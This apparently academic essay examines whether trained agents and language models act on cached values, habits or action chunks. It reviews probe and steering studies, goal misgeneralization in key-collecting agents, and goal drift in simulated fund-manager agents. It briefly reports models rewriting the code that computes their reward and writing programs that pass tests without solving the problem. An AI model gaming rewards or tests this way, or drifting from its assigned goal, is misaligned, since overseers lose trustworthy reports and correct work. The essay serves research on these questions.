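The actor with the two buttons didn't need to distinguish the blue room from the green one, although the blue room gave far more reward. If it sees the rooms through a camera, some trace of the colour will probably remain in its activations. A probe that detects this trace will predict the expected reward perfectly, but if the actor ignores colour when it chooses a button, deleting the trace won't change its choices.

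Robot policies show how easily this can happen. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed policies trained only to copy demonstrations. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks and scored every moment. The score stayed at 0 throughout a failed attempt but rose towards 1 in a successful one, with a score of about 0.61 at 50 steps before the end.

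A probe of π0.5 explained 74% of the variation in these scores, although the policy's training had no reward term. But a probe of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, explained 69%, and a random projection, which involves no learning, gave 56%. A photograph of a robot arm holding a bowl above a plate contains a lot of information about whether the robot will succeed, so a network can encode success just by encoding the scene.

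Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task at the same time step, so a probe couldn't rank them by task or elapsed time. The π0.5 probe still ranked about 92% of these pairs correctly, but it could have relied on where the objects were.

A selection program then used the probe to help choose among 16 movements that π0.5 proposed. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. However, the program also tried each movement in the simulator before choosing, and considered whether it succeeded or earned reward there. The result shows that the probe's estimate can help a program choose movements for the robot, but not that π0.5 itself uses the estimate when it chooses.

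### Controls for probes and interventions

An untrained network with the same design is a simple control. If a probe works as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the probe's success is no evidence that training taught the network about reward. For example, McInroe and colleagues saw grouping by reward in an untrained network with four different ways of setting the random weights.

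Another control is to train the same probe on the raw input. If it does equally well, it may be computing the answer itself. A probe with enough weights can also memorise its examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test for this in which each word gets a random label. A probe that learns the random labels well could be memorising the real ones too.

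The most useful control for studying habits is a clone trained to copy the agent's behaviour without receiving any reward. If a probe can recover expected reward as well from the clone as from the agent, the information needn't have come from reward training. The clone might still use that information, and only an intervention can test whether it does. Because any large enough disturbance can change behaviour, the intervention should be compared with a control, usually a change of the same size in a random direction.

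A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the direction that best reveals a concept may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the best directions for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make correct answers more likely. None changed the success rate consistently, though the tests were small.

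*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found a similar gap in Pythia models at different stages of training. A probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, but steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. A researcher who finds no effect from steering should therefore also try patching at more than one layer before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.

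### Neurons that predict success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* tests whether the neurons it calls value neurons matter to the model. Before the model starts writing, the paper's probe estimates whether the answer will be correct. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe scored 0.67 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it scored higher than the probe on both sets. Much of the probe's score could therefore come from how difficult the question looks.

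The researchers then took a 7-billion-parameter model and set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing neurons in one of these layers barely changed its recall of facts, so the model hadn't broken down completely.

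This shows that the neurons are important for solving mathematics problems, but there could be many reasons for that. If they held a value that guided choice, raising that value for one possible step should make the model prefer that step, which zeroing doesn't test. Some of the neurons may also have unusually large activations, in which case zeroing them would do more damage than zeroing ordinary neurons. The study mentions this possibility and calls its evidence preliminary.

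### Prediction errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for the learning signal that the cached-value account requires. They gave Llama 3 70B a simple text version of the two-stage task. The model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange state, then chose again to earn a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each game.

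Q-learning described the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate reward, and much better than a repetition rule based on how often the model had taken each action in that state, which did worse than guessing. A repetition rule with adjustable strength could do as well as guessing if its strength were set to zero, so the researchers probably tested a version with fixed strength. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the model used rewards, but not that it lacked a tendency to repeat actions.

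The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a set of features, with only a few active at once. One feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of the Q-learning rule. Its activation jumped when a reward or a change of state was unexpected. Switching off this feature made the model earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction error didn't make the model behave less like a Q-learner. Forcing the first feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the later signals that tracked Q-values.

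This is better evidence for value than a probe alone, because changing one part of the supposed calculation changed both the next part and the choices. But the values came from rewards listed in the context, so unlike a rat's cached values, they would disappear in a new conversation.

The same model also showed signals resembling prediction errors when it had to learn which item followed which in sequences without rewards. The model may therefore use a general mechanism for predicting what comes next, whether or not that is a reward.

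### A direction that controls preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that a model brings to a conversation. They repeatedly showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activations as it read the task.

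On new tasks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe of a separate text encoder did worse, so the content of the tasks didn't fully explain the correlations. In a second test, a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character. Gemma's probe then scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, while the text encoder's probe still scored them lower.

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. Swapping which task got the addition moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

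These results show that something close to a preference score drives the model's choices. It isn't necessarily a cached value, because the researchers calculated the scores from choices, not rewards. A kind of task that the model favours because it was common in the training text would also get a high score. The probe's readings also changed as soon as the prompt did. Adding "you adore cheese" raised them for tasks about cheese, and the shifts across such prompts correlated at 0.95 with the shifts in choice. A cached value would change only after new experience with cheese.

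### Goals as locations

A network can represent a goal internally without representing the goal's value. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained with reward to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

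About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze.

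The network uses the location of the cheese, but any agent that fetches cheese must do so, even one that stores only stimulus-response strengths. The experiment would provide better evidence about value if the researchers found a quantity that changed with the worth of the cheese while its location stayed the same.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a grid as text and had to choose moves towards a goal. A nonlinear probe reconstructed up to 76% of the cells from the model's activations. On average, it placed the goal less than two cells from its true position, even in 15-by-15 grids.

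The decoded map also helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid would have been right in the decoded map. Some of this agreement could be chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good. Overall, the true grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This affected the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to editing the prompt, so it doesn't show where the model represents the goal.

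The agent also showed something like a misplaced habit. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This association could be a stored value for keys, or could reflect how often characters in text pick them up.

### Plans in a reward-trained agent

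In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that an agent can learn to plan even if its developers don't give it a model of its environment. They studied a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box out of a corner, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

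A probe predicted, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes of the network's internal state did far better than probes of the raw board. The predictions for individual squares together formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, so the network was improving its plan while it waited.

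Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's direction for "never step here" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction that pointed the agent down the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, compared with 28 to 34% with random directions. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random directions.

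In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this type. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop.

A network trained by model-free reinforcement learning can therefore work out the consequences of its actions when it acts, unlike the caching agent of Daw and colleagues. It also keeps revising its plans, so they aren't chunks in the strict sense. These experiments changed the agent's route but not what its targets were worth, so they don't show whether the agent would abandon a target that had become worthless.

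### Plans and chunks in models that predict actions or text

Clones can also contain goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Although the recordings contained no rewards or goal labels, a probe could identify which location the recorded agent was heading for, with increasing certainty as the agent moved.

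The researchers then trained a small controller for each location to adjust the frozen network's activations. Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete new, longer sequences. Each controller acted somewhat like the name of a chunk, such as "go to the red square", although some of the skill may have come from the controllers' own training. The network still responded to its surroundings on the way, so these sequences weren't open-loop. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, while the probe remained accurate up to the last layer.

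Being able to predict an agent's later actions from its early activity is weak evidence of a chunk. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers even though the model needs no plan to write them. They count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 meets this standard when it completes "Someone who handles financial records is". Internal features for "accountant" make it write "an" instead of "a", and switching them off makes "an" less likely.

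Rhyming verse requires planning over a longer distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models write the second line of a couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the upcoming rhyme word. Patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the new line to that rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. All three models appeared to have a plan at the line break, but only Gemma used it.

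### Comparing agents that behave alike

A direct comparison of the three accounts would use agents that behave alike but learned differently. The task would have to vary reward, frequency and appearance independently. On each trial of one possible task, the agent sees two doors with different symbols, chooses one, and takes five steps to a reward behind it. The symbols come in fixed pairs, and there are four kinds of pair:

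| Kind of pair | Rewards behind the doors | Reference policy's choices | Trained actor's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, preference from reward | 1.00 and 0.86 | 50:50 | 80:20 |
| Rich, preference from frequency | 0.93 and 0.93 | 80:20 | 80:20 |
| Poor, preference from reward | 0.20 and 0.06 | 50:50 | 80:20 |
| Poor, preference from frequency | 0.13 and 0.13 | 80:20 | 80:20 |

The reference policy comes from cloning demonstrators who made these choices. Reward training then penalizes departures from the reference policy, with a penalty weight of 0.1. A reward difference of 0.14 multiplies the odds of choosing the better door by exp(0.14 / 0.1), or about 4, which turns 50:50 into 80:20. Equal rewards leave the reference policy's preference unchanged. The actor therefore has the same preference in every pair, but it comes from reward in half of them and from the frequency of the demonstrators'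 choices in the other half.

The experimenter would train three agents:

- an actor and critic that share a trunk, with the critic's head removed after training;
- a clone that predicts the actor's recorded moves one at a time, without reward;
- a clone that predicts all five moves from the first view and carries them out as a chunk.

Training would continue until all three chose each door about equally often. An untrained network and an actor with a separate critic would be further comparisons.

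The experimenter would assign symbols to rewards at random, so that a symbol's appearance gave no clue to its reward, and would use many pairs of each kind. The experimenter would then train the probes on some pairs and test whether they could predict the rewards in the others. A probe that had only memorised symbols would fail this test. The step-by-step clone serves as a control because its training data contain no information about the size of the reward behind any door. If a probe could predict reward from the clone, something in the set-up must have revealed it.

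| Test | Cached value | Value-free repetition | Action chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the difference in reward between the doors | Finds 0.14 where reward produced the preference and 0 where frequency did | Finds only the 80:20 preference, which is the same in every pair | No specific prediction |
| Deleting the direction for that difference | Preference moves towards 50:50 only where reward produced it | No effect specific to those pairs | No specific prediction |
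| Patching the first step with activity from a trial with the other door | First move changes; later moves can correct it | First move changes; later moves can correct it | All five moves change |
| A wall appears after two steps | Agent goes around it | Agent goes around it if the training data included such detours | Agent carries out the remaining moves |

The first clone should behave like value-free repetition and the second like chunking, as their training suggests. The result for the actor is harder to predict. A probe will probably find the difference between rich and poor pairs in the trunk the actor shared with the critic, but the actor may not use it. If deleting the value directions leaves the actor's preferences intact, it chooses by stimulus-response strengths alone, as in Thorndike's law of effect, and doesn't use the leftover estimate of reward. If the deletion removes the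 preferences that reward produced and leaves the others, cached value describes at least part of how the actor chooses.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison. Bush and colleagues intervened on a reward-trained agent and Zhang and colleagues probed clones, but the two studies used different tasks and very different networks. Small networks would be enough for the two-door task, so the main difficulty is matching the agents' behaviour closely rather than finding the compute to train them.

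## What insensitivity to devaluation would show about an agent's goals

Suppose an agent learns over many games to fetch a key, unlock a door and take the treasure behind it. The developers then remove the lock, and the agent still fetches the key first. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The agent learned to collect keys as a means of getting treasure.
2. Keys no longer help it get treasure.
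3. The agent still collects keys.
4. So it now wants keys for their own sake, and collecting them has become an intrinsic goal.

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, calls an outcome an end if it has value in itself, and a means if it is useful only for reaching an end. In these terms, the argument's conclusion is that keys were once a means and have become an end. If that is right, the agent might look for keys in places it has never been and resist anyone who tried to take them away. If the agent only has a habit, there is no reason to expect either behavior.

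### Agents that collect too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent much like this one in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and there the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

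Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. An agent that wanted to have keys would have no reason to chase ones it already had. It seems more likely that the agent had learned to move towards anything that looked like a key.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with shields, which protect an agent from monsters while it collects apples. When tested in 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, long enough to experience a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The 25-step agent had probably never been in a situation where shields were useless.

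This kind of gap in training is enough to produce the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary reward training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal if situations that reveal the difference are rare enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per maze, and collecting every key is a mistake in only 1% of mazes. An agent that always collects every key loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead kept choosing training mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, the failure became less common but didn't disappear.

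Step 2 of the argument also requires the agent to have learned that keys are now useless. Rigoli describes an experiment with rats that had only ever eaten a certain food while hungry. In an extinction test after a full meal, they pressed a lever for that food as often as hungry rats did. When pressing delivered the food again, they stopped after a few trials. Their earlier pressing was therefore not evidence of a new goal.

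### Was treasure ever the goal?

Step 1 assumes that the agent wanted treasure because treasure brought reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, disputes this kind of assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers a training update. When the robot puts the rubbish in the bin, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its responses to those. Even if the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.

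Turner's reply to the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward is that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

This fits the actor's update rule and weakens the argument about keys, because an agent that learned to respond directly to keys may never have treated them as a means to anything, in which case its goals wouldn't have changed when the lock disappeared. But Turner also expects capable agents to come to care about things that accompanied reward in training, such as putting rubbish away. Keys accompanied reward too, so an agent could end up wanting them. One would expect either agent to keep collecting keys.

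Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, but Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban that even these methods can train a network that plans when it acts. Such a network could plan to get reward. Language models have also read about rewards before reward training begins, and if a model already thinks about how to earn reward, training can strengthen that thinking. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary reward training to produce it on its own.

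There is a little evidence that language models can want reward. According to Schulz and Scheuber, models trained on tasks whose reward they could get without doing the task later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, but only rarely. More common shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, don't show that a model wants reward, because it may just be trying to make the tests pass.

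### Acting on an outdated value

On the cached-value account, the agent fetches the key because it still assigns picking up keys the high value it learned when keys opened the door. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as wanting keys.

A stored value acts much like a desire. It makes the agent choose keys over less valuable things and can lead it to learn new ways of getting them. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they received sugar water. The experimenters devalued the sugar water with lithium chloride, then introduced a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed this lever even though they had never pressed it before, which neither value-free repetition nor an old action chunk can easily explain. *The amygdala* describes the usual version of this test, which includes a second lever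 that does nothing, to check that the animals aren't just pressing any lever they find.

Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, but the cached-value account predicts the same pressing without assuming that the rats had gained a new goal. They had seen the cue only before good sugar water, so its stored value would still be high. Suppose that value is 1, the new lever's value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each press produces the cue and moves the lever's value towards the cue's, while the cue loses a tenth of its value each time nothing follows. The lever's value rises to about 0.39 after ten presses, then falls to 0.14 after 30 and 0.03 after 50, so the pressing should fade. If the cue had become valuable in itself, the rats should keep pressing for it even if food never followed.

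A stale estimate is therefore arguably not a goal, because it is a mistaken prediction about something else and experience would correct it. This seems right for a rat. But experience can't correct the estimate in a network with frozen weights, so the agent may keep seeking keys for as long as it is in use. Until someone trains it again, it may behave much the same whether it has an outdated estimate or an intrinsic goal.

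The agent may also have no such estimate. In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic learned to assign high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

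### Repetition and unfinished sequences

Value-free repetition gives the argument the least support. On this account, the agent fetches the key because it has nearly always done so at this point in the game, and the habit doesn't represent keys as valuable. If the agent also has a goal-directed controller, the treasure may still be that controller's only goal.

On the chunking account, the agent's goal can also be intact. Its planner chose "fetch the key, go to the door, open it" to get the treasure, and won't reconsider until the sequence ends. This alone explains only one unnecessary trip. If the agent makes the same trip in every game, its planner must keep choosing the sequence. That could be sensible, since the sequence still ends in treasure and fetching the key may take less time than working out a new route.

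### A blocked route to the key

Suppose the experimenter walls off the usual path to the key but leaves a longer route. The door to the treasure is still open.

- An agent that uses **cached values** chooses the action with the highest stored value from where it now stands. If it has never been on the longer path and stores a separate value for each place, it has to find the way by trial and error. A neural network might generalise from other mazes and go straight round.
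- Under **value-free repetition**, the agent does what it has usually done in that spot, which may mean walking into the wall. It takes the longer path only if it often did so before, or if the new situation resembles one where it did.
- An agent in the middle of an **action chunk** makes its remaining moves, wall or no wall. When the sequence ends, the planner can notice the open door and head for the treasure.
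- An agent that can plan and has keys as an **intrinsic goal** works out the longer path and takes it, provided the key is worth the extra walk.

Going round the wall is only modest evidence of an intrinsic goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent could already find keys in mazes it had never seen, because every training maze was different. A network trained this way might get round a new wall just by moving towards keys as it learned to. The test gives stronger evidence if the new route requires something the agent has never done to get a key, such as pushing a block out of the way.

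Failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be bad at finding its way. The experimenter could check by putting treasure where the key was. If the agent goes round the wall for treasure but not for a key, it can find the route but doesn't value the key enough to make the detour.

Langosco and colleagues also describe a way to measure whether a path looks goal-directed. It compares the path's probability if the agent were trying to reach some goal with its probability if the agent were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent was pursuing a goal when its path led to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else. The method can distinguish a memorised route from a flexible approach to a place, but it doesn't show whether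 the agent values the place for itself, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Costs, protection and feedback

An agent that has keys as a goal should be willing to give something up for them. The agent with the shields ended up with fewer apples, but it may not have taken that loss into account. Varying the number of apples an agent must give up for a key would be more informative. If the agent gives up one apple for a key but not five, it is weighing keys against apples. A bare habit or an action chunk wouldn't produce this pattern, though a cached value could.

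Protecting keys requires more foresight. Suppose the agent learns that another player will take its keys unless it first closes a gate. If it has never closed a gate or lost a key, it has no stored value or habit for closing the gate. But it might also protect the keys because it expects to need them for another door. The experimenter would have to rule out such uses, perhaps by making clear to the agent that the game contains no more locks.

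The agent should also keep seeking keys after repeatedly finding that they lead to nothing else. This experience would lower a cached value and give a planner reason to abandon an old sequence. Persistence alone wouldn't establish an intrinsic goal, since a strong habit can also survive such experience. Schulz and Scheuber's test of what an agent knows about its outcomes would help distinguish the two. The best evidence for an intrinsic goal would be an agent that correctly predicts that keys will bring it nothing else, but still finds new ways to get them and makes sacrifices to do so.

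Everitt and colleagues ran a related test of persistence in language models. They asked a model to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and they observed whether the model started again. Starting again is a natural sign of commitment to a goal, but the goal comes from the instruction, so the test doesn't show that the model cares about towers for their own sake.

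### Stopping does not prove planning

An agent that stops when an outcome loses its value may be using a successor representation instead of planning. In *Predictive representations*, such an agent calculates the value of a state as:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M is the agent's stored estimate of how often it will visit a later state s′, with visits further in the future counting for less, and R is the reward there. If treasure becomes worthless, only R changes, so M is still correct.

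Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people use stored predictions of this kind. Participants learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences again, with either the two rewards swapped or the rewards unchanged but each sequence now leading to the other's ending. In both cases, participants should have switched to the starting picture that used to lead to $1.

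A planner would switch whether the rewards or the sequence had changed, and an agent with ordinary cached values would switch in neither case. An agent with a successor representation would switch only when the rewards had swapped, because it would still expect each starting picture to lead to its old ending. People adapted in both cases but did significantly better after the rewards had swapped. Slower learning about changes in the sequence could also explain this difference. To test this, the researchers changed the reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid, since a successor representation barely includes such places. People again did worse than after an ordinary change of reward, which suggests that they combine planning with stored predictions.

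The key collector could have the same weakness. Removing the lock changes where an action leads, but not what the treasure is worth. An agent with a successor representation would still predict that it can't get the treasure without the key, so it would keep fetching the key. It would stop at once if the treasure became worthless. Such an agent would collect useless keys even though treasure is its only goal.

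### Goal drift in simulated traders

Some language models have continued to pursue a temporary goal when they should have switched to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund, with the main goal of reducing the emissions of the companies in it. As a step towards that goal, the models were told to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. The researchers wanted to study early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts a means as a permanent goal.

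All four models drifted more after longer periods of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. Failing to sell was generally the larger problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought low-emission stocks after the switch but kept many of its old ones. This is odd if it had come to want profit, because it should then also have kept buying profitable stocks.

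Arike and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Distance from the instructions.** They replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so a long gap after the instructions isn't enough to cause it.
- **Pattern-matching.** They replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless strings. Drift increased with the number of such responses, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most.
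- **Reasoning about the goal.** They had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rounds and the other way round. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

The report calls the pattern-matching result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't significant, but a few paragraphs later it describes pattern-matching as the "primary mechanism behind goal drift". The weaker wording is more accurate. A model that copied meaningless strings would get the maximum drift score because it wouldn't be trading. The test shows that models can be drawn into copying their earlier responses, but it doesn't show that copying caused them to keep seeking profit.

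*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using the same simulation with newer models. The goal was now profit, and messages in the simulation pressed the models to favour low emissions. On their own, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, they generally drifted further. They had never pursued the wrong goal themselves, so they can't have come to value it by pursuing it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

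Some of the drift may also have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt explained that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In other runs, models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks.

In the version closest to devaluation, each model sought profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that kept seeking profit had overlooked the new instructions or had set them aside because of their earlier actions. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only goals given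 in prompts, not intrinsic ones.

### Ruling out the rival explanations

Schulz and Scheuber propose a standard of evidence that would help with such cases. They ask when psychiatrists can learn about a process in people from a state in an AI system, but much of their answer also applies to claims about goals.

An experimenter first has to show that the agent's history caused the change, by comparing the agent with an identical copy that lacks that history. To support a claim that the agent has acquired a lasting goal, the experimenter also has to show that the change survives a fresh conversation, which would remove whatever the profit-seeking rounds had done to the traders.

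The experimenter then has to rule out explanations that involve no such process. A language model may continue after devaluation because it is reproducing behaviour described in texts about habits. If the change is in the context, the experimenter can ask other models to predict the result. A result they predict correctly doesn't help distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text. If the change is in the weights, the experimenter can give an untrained copy a written account of the training. If that copy also fetches useless keys, the experiment can't show that training did more than a description would.

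Finally, the result has to fit one account and not its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with learned helplessness. After receiving shocks they couldn't control, dogs failed to escape later shocks that they could have ended. They might have learned that nothing they did made a difference, or passivity might be the default response to long shocks, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour, and decades of experiments didn't decide between them. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. The next day these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the default-passivity account predicts.

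A devaluation experiment can't distinguish between the accounts if they all predict that the agent will continue. Schulz and Scheuber warn that devaluation tasks are simple enough for a machine to solve in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little. They put most weight on silencing the pathway from cue to response, because this leaves the agent's input unchanged, so the text it has read can't explain a change in behaviour. Nobody has yet run their proposed experiment. In their audit of 43 studies that induced or described psychiatric states in machines, only three tested a named account against its rivals, and none of those was conclusive.

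One of their controls would suit the key collector. The experimenter trains two identical copies that pick up the same number of keys and receive the same amount of treasure, but only one copy needs a key to get treasure. If both copies later collect useless keys, repetition may be enough to explain it. If only the copy that needed keys does so, the link between keys and treasure must have mattered, and the blocked route and the varying price could then help show whether that copy values keys for themselves.
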